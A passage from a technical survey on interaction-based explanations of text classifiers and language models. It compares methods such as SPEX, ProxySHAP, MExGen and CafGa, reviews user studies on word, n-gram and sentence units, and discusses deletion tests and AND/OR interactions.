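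A conference poster by Butler and colleagues reports that, on these reviews, SPEX needed 12.8, 10.6 or 8.6 times as many runs as ProxySPEX to reach the same R², depending on the level. ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast, because DistilBERT runs quickly and fitting the trees takes time. For an image-captioning model that is slower to run, ProxySPEX was about five times as fast. With equal numbers of runs, SPEX was often faster.

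### What a high R² leaves out

R² measures how accurate the predictions are for random masks, which remove about half of the words. In a 100-word review, more than 99% of such masks leave between 35 and 65 words. The masked texts are therefore hardly ever close to the full review, which is the text being explained.

This favours small combinations. Both words of a pair remain in a quarter of the masks, but all five words of a longer phrase remain in only one in 32. If the phrase has an effect only when it is complete, it contributes about an eighth as much to the variation in outputs as a single word with an equal effect, so a surrogate can leave it out and still have a high R². The finding that small combinations are enough therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the masks.

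The measure also favours methods that fit their scores to such masks, as SPEX, ProxySPEX and Faith-Banzhaf do. Estimated Shapley values had an R² of 0.62 on the shortest reviews and −17.31 on the longest. They divide the output for the full text among its words and are not meant to predict outputs for half-masked texts, so a low R² does not make them wrong.

The deletion test is a useful second check because it starts from the actual review. The researchers removed the few words that each surrogate predicted would change the output most. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX did about as well as second-order indices, and on longer reviews it beat methods that score single words. ProxySPEX also found more influential words than LASSO. Removing three to seven words from reviews of 256 to 512 words changed the score by roughly its original size. A good result in a deletion test doesn't confirm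 the individual interactions.

*SPEX* also gives an example of an interaction that can be checked by rewording the text. GPT-4o mini had to judge whether "you should not pull the lever" is true in an altered trolley problem, where the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

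*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the error rate to almost zero. This is better evidence than another masking test because the reworded question is still natural English. However, the test used only one question and did not include a comparison with replacing four other words.

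### When many combinations matter

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the value function is not sparse, but their results do not show how often that happens. SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest. A plausible explanation for the drop is that long reviews contain many small effects, which blur the sums and make decoding harder. They are unlikely to contain fewer combinations than short reviews. On the longest reviews, the surrogate had an R² of 0.71, so it left 29% of the variation unexplained.

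Sparsity seems to hold less well for some other tasks. Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on a language model that answered questions about paragraphs, some of which required counting or arithmetic. For paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, the R² was 0.48 for SPEX and 0.43 for LIME. The combinations that SPEX found added little to the word scores, and neither method described the model well.

ProxySPEX has a similar problem, since its coefficients describe the trees and not the classifier. Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees predict the classifier poorly, the interactions may not represent the classifier's reasoning. Users can check how well the trees predict the classifier by measuring R² on masks they did not use for fitting.

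### Correcting the trees

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) try to remove the errors that the trees introduce. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, but it calculates the chosen type of interaction directly from the trees. The Fourier step in ProxySPEX can take time proportional to 4 to the power of the tree's depth, so it works best with shallow trees. The direct calculation avoids this growth and was orders of magnitude faster in their tests.

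The correction uses the fact that these interactions add up across functions:

interaction in the classifier = interaction in the trees + interaction in the remaining errors

For example, if the trees give "not good" an interaction of −2 and the errors contain an interaction of −1, the corrected interaction is −3. ProxySHAP estimates the interaction in the errors from the masks it has already used, so the correction needs no extra classifier runs.

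However, that estimate is noisy. Thies and colleagues prove that for interactions of k ≥ 2 words, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. For a 400-word review and 20,000 runs, this ratio is 0.02 for pairs and 8 for triples. They therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. To find combinations of three or more words in a long review, users usually have to rely on the trees alone.

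Thies and colleagues compared the estimates with the true interaction values on 54 datasets, which included text, images and tables. ProxySHAP's errors were smaller, often by several orders of magnitude, than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that lists every combination. Comparing estimates with true values avoids the problems of R² on random masks, but the true values are hard to obtain. The researchers calculated them from every subset only for inputs of up to 25 features. For larger inputs, they needed models with a special structure, such as trees, whose interactions have an exact formula. They note that a tree-based method may have an advantage when it explains a tree-based model. ProxySHAP's accuracy on long film reviews is therefore still uncertain.

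### Reading the result

Both original papers name readability as a limitation. Kang and colleagues write that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues find them harder to parse than word scores. A list of 200 coefficients may be shorter than a list of scores for all 400 words of a review, but the same word can appear in many entries. To find what "never" contributes, a reader has to combine all the groups that contain it. Converting the coefficients into ordinary interactions gives them a clearer meaning but can make the list longer, because one five-word coefficient contributes to the interactions of all 31 groups its words can form.

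The poster uses a mixed film review to illustrate the kind of result the method aims for. The strongest entries include "embraces bold visuals" at +57, "rarely drags" at +41 and "glaring plot holes" at −70. These are easy to understand because each one is a phrase from the review. The pair "film" and "its" is further down the list, at +4. It may help the surrogate predict the classifier's output, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

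## Words, n-grams, sentences or chosen groups: what helps readers

A list of 200 word combinations may describe a classifier accurately but be too long for a person to read. Larger units make explanations shorter, and several research groups have tested whether they also help people more. The user studies of ACD and anchors don't establish this, because the methods they compared differed both in the units they showed and in how they calculated scores.

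### The same scores for words and n-grams

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared explanations made of single words with explanations made of n-grams, using the same underlying word scores. They trained convolutional networks to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers as computer science, mathematics or physics. Two of their methods, LRP and DeepLIFT, trace a network's output back through its layers to score each word. One version of each method showed readers the three highest-scoring words. The other added up the word scores inside every n-gram of two to four words and showed readers the three highest-scoring n-grams.

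Participants did three tasks:

- **Judging a model.** They saw the same text with highlights from a better and a worse classifier, and chose the more reasonable one.
- **Justifying a prediction.** They saw only the three words or n-grams behind a confident prediction, and guessed the class.
- **Checking an uncertain prediction.** They saw the class probabilities and the evidence for and against a prediction with a probability below 0.7, and guessed the true class without reading the text.

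A right answer earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 otherwise, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The questions about reviews went to 367 crowd workers, and those about abstracts went to 121 students and graduates in technical subjects. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of which the classifier had got wrong.

| Average score | Judging, reviews | Judging, abstracts | Justifying, reviews | Justifying, abstracts | Checking, reviews | Checking, abstracts |
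|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
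| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

N-grams helped in the two tasks where participants could not see the text. In one case the classifier leaned towards physics, but a participant confidently recognised a computer science paper from LRP n-grams such as "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients".

Some of this gain comes from showing more text, since three n-grams contain 6 to 12 words. When participants guessed the class of an abstract, switching from words to n-grams raised the score by 0.22 for a random selection and by 0.18 for LRP. On reviews, LRP gained more (0.13) than the random selection (0.06). LIME's single words scored higher in this task than any n-gram method, so choosing good words mattered more than showing their neighbours.

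N-grams made little difference for judging a model. On reviews, no method did significantly better than a random selection. On abstracts that both classifiers had labelled correctly, LRP scored 0.24 with n-grams and −0.01 with words, but when both classifiers were wrong, no method was clearly best. Participants tended to prefer the explanation that showed more evidence. They also gave lower ratings to fragments that ignored grammar, such as "greedy algorithm. In this paper, we".

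Neither unit protected people from the classifier's mistakes. In the checking task, every method had a negative average score on the texts the classifier got wrong.

### Similar models and similar explanations

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared tokens with sentences. The texts were IMDB reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone. The study mainly used SHAP, which masks random sets of features and estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear function to the classifier's outputs.

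Their randomisation tests check whether explanations stay the same when they should and change when they should. In the first test, they trained two copies of a classifier on the same data from different random starting weights. The two copies of BERT agreed on 98% of IMDB reviews, so a robust method should pick out similar features for both. In the second test, they replaced the trained weights in the final layers with random ones. That copy can no longer do the task, so its explanations should be different. In both tests, they took the top quarter of the features from each copy and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both.

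| BERT on IMDB, share of reviews | Tokens | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained copies have the same top quarter | 0% | 53% |
| Trained and untrained copies share nothing in the top quarter | 8% | 49% |

Across three datasets and four types of classifier, sentences did better in 8 of 12 cases in the first test and 10 of 12 in the second. With integrated gradients instead of SHAP, sentences did worse in 10 of 12 cases in the second test.

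The IMDB figures are less impressive than they look. An average review has ten sentences, so the top quarter contains two or three. Two random selections from ten sentences have nothing in common 62% of the time if each contains two sentences, and 29% of the time if each contains three. The 49% figure is therefore close to chance. Chance can't explain why both trained copies had identical top sentences for 53% of the reviews, but tokens could hardly match that result, because with hundreds of tokens even slight differences in scores make an exact match nearly impossible. On Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, the two trained copies agreed less on sentences than on tokens for all four classifiers.

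The first test also assumes that classifiers with the same predictions work in the same way. If one copy relies on "dull" and the other on "slow", faithful explanations of the two should differ. When both words are in the same sentence, sentence scores don't show this difference, and the test counts that as robustness.

### Fewer units, steadier estimates

Because SHAP masks features at random, running it twice on the same text can give different explanations. Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on each text and compared the top quarter of features from each run. Sentences gave more consistent results than tokens for every dataset and classifier, with a median overlap that was 62 to 67 percentage points higher on IMDB and 12 to 36 points higher on Wikipedia.

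The reason is mostly the number of subsets SHAP has to cover. It could run the classifier 2,048 times, plus two for each unit. Ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, so SHAP can test them all without random sampling. A review of 232 words has about 7 × 10⁶⁹ subsets, and any feasible sample is a tiny fraction of that.

Masking whole sentences makes the scores stable. When Zafar and colleagues instead masked tokens and summed the token scores in each sentence, the advantage over token-level explanations largely disappeared, with differences ranging from −17 to +13 points.

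The two procedures can also disagree without sampling error. Suppose three words have an interaction of 3, with two of them in one sentence and the third in another. Shapley values for words give each word 1, so the sentences receive 2 and 1. Shapley values for sentences give each sentence 1.5. Both results are correct, but the first procedure divides the credit among words and the second among sentences.

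### Reading with highlights

Zafar and colleagues tested which unit helps people by having crowd workers label 50 texts each. Some workers saw plain texts, some saw the top tokens highlighted, and some saw the top sentences highlighted. The highlights covered 10% of the text in both cases, which meant truncating long sentences.

| | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Minutes for 50 reviews | Minutes for 50 articles |
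|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 87% | 62% | 35 | 38 |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% | 35 | 52 |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 35 | 34 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences help people significantly more than tokens do, but in their own tests the difference in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The p-values were 0.03 on film reviews and 0.10 on Wikipedia, above the corrected threshold of 0.017. The samples of 2,150 and 1,950 answers are also effectively smaller, because they came from about 43 and 39 people who gave 50 answers each, and one person's answers are not independent. The saving of 18 minutes on Wikipedia is more striking, though times varied widely between people.

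On film reviews, people did best with no highlights. Sentiment is easy to read, so highlights can only distract. People also had to identify the true class rather than the classifier's prediction, so the task measured how well highlights help people read, not how well they explain a classifier.

Readers may want an explanation of why the highlighted text is relevant, which no choice of unit can provide. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting fake reviews, the vast majority of participants judged word highlighting negatively. One asked for a short note beside the highlights saying why they were relevant.

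### From sentences back to words

A highlighted sentence usually includes many words that the classifier does not need. Zafar and colleagues deleted features in order of their SHAP scores until the prediction changed. For BERT on IMDB, they had to delete 15% of the text when the features were tokens and 61% when the features were sentences. Sentences also required more deletion for every other dataset and classifier.

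PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library, is one of two methods that try to combine the speed of large units with the precision of small ones. It starts from a tree of nested word groups and divides the credit from the top down. The results are Owen values, the group-based Shapley values that SCAR also uses. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs needed for an exact answer grows with the square of the number of words instead of doubling with each word. For a long text, the method can leave clusters undivided, which gives every token in such a cluster the same score.

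The other method is MExGen, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, designed for models that write summaries or answer questions. It works in stages:

1. A program splits the text into sentences and scores each one.
2. It selects the sentences with the highest scores, or lets the user select some.
3. It splits those into phrases or words, keeps the other sentences whole, and scores everything again.

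Suppose a text has 20 sentences of 20 words each, and the program splits only the top-scoring sentence into words. It scores 20 units in the first round and 39 in the second (the other 19 sentences and the 20 words). At ten runs per unit, those 59 units take 590 runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 400 words separately. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two rounds to find the evidence behind language models' answers.

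The saving depends on the first round selecting the right sentence. In "The acting is superb but the plot is dreadful", the strong positive and negative effects may cancel, so the sentence scores near zero and the program never examines its parts.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the methods by removing the top-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measuring the average change in the output. One version of MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP on all five combinations of model and dataset. The gap was smallest for one of the summarising models (31.7 against 30.7) and largest for the other (14.7 against 10.7).

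They also surveyed 88 people at a technology company who work with language models. In one part, each person compared two explanations of a news article's summary, one with only sentence scores and one that added finer scores. Participants showed no significant preference for either. The extra detail may still have been accurate, because the survey measured what people liked and not what they learned from it.

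### Groups that the reader chooses

PartitionSHAP and MExGen set the units by rule. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that lets users choose them, starting from words, sentences or paragraphs and then isolating any stretch of text. The tool estimates a Shapley value for each group in the same way as SHAP. Because language models can answer the same question differently each time, the tool collects ten answers for every masked text and uses the share that match a target answer as the value function.

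In their example, GPT-4o mini was asked whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer who loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the model correctly advised against it. Sentence scores picked out the two sentences with the relevant facts, but did not show whether the model's answer depended on tartare being the *only* dish. The user then had phrases such as "signature and only dish" scored separately, and their scores were high.

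CafGa checks such a regrouping with two curves. The deletion curve plots how far the output moves from the original output as groups are removed from the full text, highest score first. The insertion curve plots how far the output still is from the original as groups are added to an empty text in the same order. If the scores are good, the deletion curve rises quickly and the insertion curve falls quickly. The horizontal axis counts words, not groups, so larger groups have no advantage. In the restaurant example, the fidelity score calculated from the curves rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the regrouping. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the check is partly circular, because both the group scores and the curves come from masking.

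Ten people tried the tool, six of them with experience in machine learning. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users gave it 5.0 for ease of use and the novices 3.0. Both groups found it helpful for understanding the model, with ratings of 5.8 and 6.3.

Four other people, who all work with AI, compared these users' explanations with those from MExGen and PartitionSHAP for the same predictions. On average across five kinds of task, they chose the hand-made explanation as most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. The hand-made groups did best, at 75%, on questions that require combining several facts, but only tied with PartitionSHAP on faulty prompts.

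The percentages are rough because they come from only four judges and 40 choices. The judges chose the explanation they felt informed them best, and nobody tested whether they could then predict the model's behaviour. People who group words by hand tend to isolate the phrases they expect to matter, and an influential word they leave inside a large group cannot stand out. The curves limit this risk only if the user also tries other groupings.

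### Features for a whole conversational turn

The same trade-off appears when researchers explain a language model through its internal activity instead of its input words. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into features, normally one token at a time, and each feature can be summarised in a short description. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activity over a whole turn of a conversation before breaking it into features. They estimate that, for a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, this reduces a map of how features influence each other from 128,000 nodes to about 5,000. Their tests had no human participants. A language model acting as judge found the turn-averaged descriptions more complete in 87.9% of comparisons with the alternatives. For a wrong answer to a number puzzle, these descriptions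 included the error, which the per-token features missed. But when the judge had to pick the matching text out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the strongest per-token features. Averaging keeps the topic and tone of a turn but discards the details that distinguish it from similar ones.

### Grouping words and measuring their interaction

A score for a group of words does not show how the words combine. For example, T-EBAnO, a method from *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2021), groups words by sentence, by part of speech, and by clustering those with similar embeddings in the network. It removes each group, and each pair of groups, and measures the effect on an index from −1 to 1. A fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to about 0.56 gives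 a value of 0.5.

Ventura and colleagues applied the method to BERT's predictions for 400 IMDB reviews and counted the reviews in which at least one removal reached 0.5:

| Kind of group | Single groups | Pairs included |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 22% | 30% |
| Parts of speech | 33% | 70% |
| Clusters of similar words | 75% | 86% |

Sentences did worst, presumably because the verdict usually appears in several sentences of a review. But the comparison is uneven, because all the adjectives or verbs in a review can add up to far more text than one sentence.

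In one hostile review, removing either all the adjectives or all the verbs barely changed the prediction, but removing both reversed it. The probabilities below are approximate and were calculated from the formula for the index.

| Removed | Index | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.99 |
| Adjectives | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Verbs | 0.137 | 0.91 |
| Adjectives and verbs | 0.915 | 0.08 |

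With the rest of the review in place, either the adjectives or the verbs are enough to keep the prediction negative, so it flips only when both are removed. The interaction of the two groups is 0.99 − 0.91 − 0.99 + 0.08 = −0.83, the same kind of overlap as between "bad" and "awful". This suggests a simpler explanation than that of Ventura and colleagues, who conclude that the words combine into more complex concepts.

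Readers can't tell from the combined group's score of 0.915 whether it reflects this overlap or a real combination such as a negation. The same is true of group scores in CafGa or MExGen. Both invented "not good" classifiers give the phrase a score of −1.5, although only one of them handles negation. Once a reader has chosen a group, measuring the interaction between its two halves takes four classifier runs.

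## Tests of whether multi-word explanations follow the model

Computing the interaction between two parts of a text takes four classifier runs, three of them with words missing, and the classifier may react to the gaps as well as to the remaining words. For most classifiers, the true interactions are unknown, so researchers can't check the result against them. They have therefore trained networks on artificial tasks with known rules, compared different explanations of the same classifier, and checked whether the same interactions appear in other models.

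### Languages with known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small LSTMs to recognise correct strings in artificial languages. In one language, the first two symbols have to be identical and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is correct and "cabcb" is not. Only the interaction between the first two symbols should matter. In another language, Dyck-2, round and square brackets have to nest properly, as in "([])", and each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner. Incorrect strings differed from correct ones by a single symbol.

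The networks classified every training and test string correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can do this only by following the rule, because no shortcut works for every string. They then used several methods to rank each symbol's interactions with all the others. A method scores 1 if the correct partner always ranks first, 0 if it always ranks last, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

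Every method in the table needs a baseline to replace the missing symbols. Pair removal replaces two symbols and records the change in the output, while Archipelago keeps the two symbols and replaces the rest. Integrated Hessians, the method from *Explaining Explanations*, measures how much one symbol's contribution depends on another along a path from the baseline to the real string.

| Score on brackets | Zeros | Brackets of the other type | Average over correct strings | Sampled to fit the remaining symbols |
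|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair removal | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – |

No method did well with a baseline of zeros, a common choice. Swapping round and square brackets changes every symbol but keeps the nesting intact. Three methods got perfect or nearly perfect scores with this baseline, but it depends on knowing the language, and English has no equivalent. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining symbols worked almost as well and requires only the original data.

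Archipelago did not score above 0.554 on brackets with any baseline. On the language with two identical symbols, it had a perfect score with incorrect strings as its baseline but only 0.24 with correct ones, while Integrated Hessians had a perfect score with correct strings and 0.31 with incorrect ones. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail is therefore too strong. However, someone who doesn't already know the rule has no way to tell which baseline to use.

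The test checks rankings, not the sign or size of an interaction. Pair removal reached 1.000 on brackets even though its phrase scores include the separate effects of the two symbols. A high test result therefore shows that a method can find which symbols belong together, but not that it measures their joint effect correctly.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema repeated the test with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens and assumed that each word should interact most strongly with its grammatical parent. In "the film", for example, the parent of "the" is "film".

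| Score on English sentences | Zeros | Padding tokens | Words sampled separately | Words sampled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair removal | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Zeros had been a poor baseline for brackets but were among the best for English. Sampled words had worked well for brackets, but with them pair removal scored only at chance level for English. The methods may behave differently on a larger network, or RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical links than the test assumes. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because the true interactions are again unknown. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, with a rank correlation of −0.38 for pair removal with padding tokens.

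The experiment did not include replacements that fit the remaining words, which were the best general-purpose baseline for brackets. It also covered only pairs, so neither language tests the larger combinations that SPEX looks for. For now, success on an artificial language shows that a method can work, but it is a poor guide to choosing a method for film reviews.

### One classifier explained in three ways

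A different approach is to keep the classifier the same and change the unit of explanation. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Chapter 2 of Sun's 2026 thesis reprints this work.

The classifiers were the transformers BERT and BART. In SNLI, as in MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in FEVER it is to decide whether a claim follows from a piece of evidence. Every pair in an explanation has one member in each of the two texts. The scores came from Shapley values, integrated gradients or attention weights, which control how much a transformer draws on one token when it processes another.

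The span pairs are built from the token pairs, whose scores form a network in which tokens are the nodes and a higher score means a stronger link. The Louvain algorithm, a standard way of finding clusters in networks, divides the tokens into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Within a group, neighbouring tokens from the same text form a span, and a span from one text is paired with a span from the other.

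Sun and colleagues describe the score of a span pair as the average of its token-pair scores, but their formula divides the sum by the number of tokens instead of the number of token pairs. If every token pair scores 1, a pair of two-token spans scores 4/4 = 1, and a pair of four-token spans scores 16/8 = 2. If the software follows the formula, longer spans have an advantage in the ranking.

To make the explanations comparable, the researchers counted the different tokens in the top span pairs. If the top three span pairs contained 18 different tokens, the token explanation got its 18 highest-ranked tokens, and the token-pair explanation got enough pairs to reach 18 tokens. They then checked whether masking these tokens changed the predicted class, and whether the class stayed the same when only these tokens remained.

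With two datasets, two classifiers and three sources of scores, there were 12 comparisons:

- When the selected tokens were masked, single tokens did best in 7 comparisons and token pairs in 5. Span pairs never came first, although they always did better than a random selection.
- When only the selected tokens remained, span pairs did best in 7 comparisons and single tokens in 3. On FEVER, however, both kinds of pairs struggled to beat a random selection.

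Span pairs do worse in the masking test because words such as "the" and "of" take up part of their allowance. Their advantage when everything else is masked may come partly from these same words, which leave the classifier with readable fragments instead of isolated tokens.

Both tests also turn the pairs into a list of tokens before masking them. An explanation that links "Los Angeles County" to the wrong part of the claim therefore gets the same result as one that links it correctly, as long as the tokens are the same. The comparison shows which unit selects influential tokens, but not whether the paired tokens interact.

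### Agreement with human annotations

In the datasets that Sun and colleagues used, people had marked which spans in the two texts match. The table shows the average precision of the span pairs against these annotations. Average precision is high when the pairs that people marked rank above the others.

| Agreement of span pairs (%) | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
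| BERT, SNLI | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| BERT, FEVER | 19.9 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 19.3 |
| BART, SNLI | 37.4 | 47.3 | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| BART, FEVER | 22.9 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |

The best of the 12 results, 57.4%, is well above the 33.8% for random span pairs. Token pairs scored by attention reached 37.0% for the same classifier and dataset. Most of the other 11 results are much closer to chance, and span pairs based on Shapley values fell below the random result for BERT on SNLI.

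Agreement for the best span pairs rose to 78.3% when the comparison ignored the links and used only the selected tokens. That figure means little, because random span pairs reached 77.0%. SNLI sentences are short, and the annotations evidently cover most of their tokens.

Shapley values were among the best ways to score pairs in the masking test, but for BERT they had the lowest agreement with people on linked pairs. The results for BART were mixed. Agreement with people measures only plausibility, so low agreement doesn't mean the Shapley values are unfaithful.

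In another test, Sun and colleagues trained a second network to predict the classifier's answers from texts with the explanations marked in them. Span pairs helped most in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F1, a measure of accuracy. The test texts were marked too. The explanations added no new words to them, but the choice of words to mark could still reveal the classifier's answer.

### Why longer phrases are harder to test

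Matching the number of tokens matters because removing more words usually changes the output more, even if none of them is important. Suppose removing "dull" changes a classifier's score by 0.6 and removing each of ten unimportant words on its own changes it by 0.1. Removing a phrase made of those ten words changes the score by 1.0, so a deletion test ranks the phrase above "dull".

Dividing by the number of words corrects this example but undervalues phrases whose words matter only together. If the classifier responds only to the complete phrase "second to none", removing any one word has the same effect as removing all three. Dividing by length then gives each word a score equal to the full effect and the phrase a third of that, although no word has any effect alone.

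Setting one limit for all explanations avoids the division, but someone has to choose it. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that the right limit is hard to choose without human annotations, and that using a different limit for each dataset makes the scores incomparable. It therefore averages results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. However, removing half of a text may leave something unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

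*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) notes that the test therefore measures the classifier's behaviour on texts unlike those it was trained on or will be used on. Masking the phrase "not worth the price of a ticket" in a review may change the output because it removes the criticism or because the classifier handles seven blanks in a row erratically. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that repeatedly masking words also affects a classifier's internal representations of a text, and with them the automated faithfulness scores.

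Comparing explanations of equal length by masking their words can still be unfair, because a classifier may react differently to one ten-word gap than to ten scattered one-word gaps. A fairer comparison uses random features of the same shape. Sun and colleagues compared span pairs with random span pairs, and token pairs with random token pairs.

Filling the gap with sampled words, as SOC does with the neighbours of a phrase, makes the text more natural. But the replacements have to come from somewhere:

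- **Words chosen to fit the rest of the text.** These give the most natural result but, as with anchors, they can restore what the test was meant to remove. If a review says "the plot is dull and the acting is" and the last word is missing, a language model is likely to suggest another criticism.
- **Words chosen without regard to the rest.** These remove the information properly, but they can produce sentences that nobody would write. Jumelet and Zuidema cite an argument for this option from research on causality, which is that removing a feature should also break its connection with the features that remain.

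Long phrases make both options harder. A gap of ten words has far more possible fillings than a gap of one, so the average needs more samples, and the classifier must run on each one. The result also depends on the sampled texts, which can add opinions that weren't in the review.

Some remedies change the masking instead. *Gender Bias in Explainability* describes a softer test that sets a random share of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. The share is larger for tokens the explanation ranks as more important. This avoids blanking out whole words, although partly erased embeddings are not normal input either. The test also requires a score for every token, so a phrase's score has to be divided among its words, which again hides the interaction between them.

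*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a model built to handle masked words. Blanks are then ordinary input, which makes the deletion test easier to interpret. But the test can't show whether an explanation was right about an existing classifier that wasn't built this way.

### AND interactions reproduce any function

Another line of research bases its claim to faithfulness on a mathematical result. It uses AND interactions, which are the Harsanyi dividends from the first section. An AND interaction takes effect only if all of its words are present. For a group of words S, it is

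I(S) = sum over all T within S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in S and T. For two words this is the familiar interaction formula. For three words it is

I(a, b, c) = v(a, b, c) − v(a, b) − v(a, c) − v(b, c) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(nothing).

A text of n words has 2ⁿ groups of words, including the empty group, whose interaction is v(nothing). The interactions of all the groups within an unmasked set T add up to exactly v(T). *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the universal matching property.

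The proof is short. Write out every interaction in the sum and count how often v(L) appears, where L is a smaller set that lacks m of the words in T. It appears once with a plus sign, in the interaction of L itself. It appears m times with a minus sign, in the groups with one more word, then m(m − 1)/2 times with a plus sign, in the groups with two more, and so on. The total is

1 − m + m(m − 1)/2 − … = (1 − 1)ᵐ = 0.

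Every output therefore cancels except v(T), which appears once.

The proof doesn't require v to be a trained classifier. Suppose we choose the outputs for "not good" by rolling dice, and get 3 for the empty text, 5 for "not", 1 for "good" and 6 for both words. The interactions are then 2 for "not", −2 for "good" and 6 − 5 − 1 + 3 = 3 for the pair. Added to the output for the empty text, they reproduce the full output exactly (3 + 2 − 2 + 3 = 6), even though no reasoning produced the outputs. An exact match therefore shows only that 2ⁿ outputs can be rewritten as 2ⁿ interactions.

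### How much depends on sparsity

The claim that interactions reveal something about a model therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that a few interactions are enough to approximate the model's outputs. SPEX also assumes sparsity. A few interactions would not normally be enough to reproduce random outputs. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output for every masked version of a question.

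This is real evidence, but 3% of the possible interactions can still be a long list. One of their example questions has 13 words, including the answer options. They count AND and OR interactions separately, so there are 16,384 possible interactions, and 3% of those is about 490. That is far fewer than the 8,192 masked texts, but still too many for a useful explanation of one short question.

There is also a proof that interactions are sparse under certain conditions, which Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) set out in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*:

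- Very large groups of words have no interactions.
- The average output rises as more words are unmasked.
- The average output doesn't fall too steeply when fewer words are unmasked.

These conditions are plausible for many texts, but negation can break them. In the first "not good" classifier, the score for the negative class is 0 for the empty text, −0.75 on average for a single word and 1.5 for both words. The average score falls before it rises, so the proof does not apply to this text.

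### OR interactions and the choice between descriptions

OR interactions, which take effect if at least one of their words is present, make the description shorter when words are interchangeable. Suppose a review contains five insults, and any one of them is enough to lower the score by 1. Describing this with AND interactions takes 31 numbers, one for every non-empty group of the five words, while OR interactions need only one number, −1.

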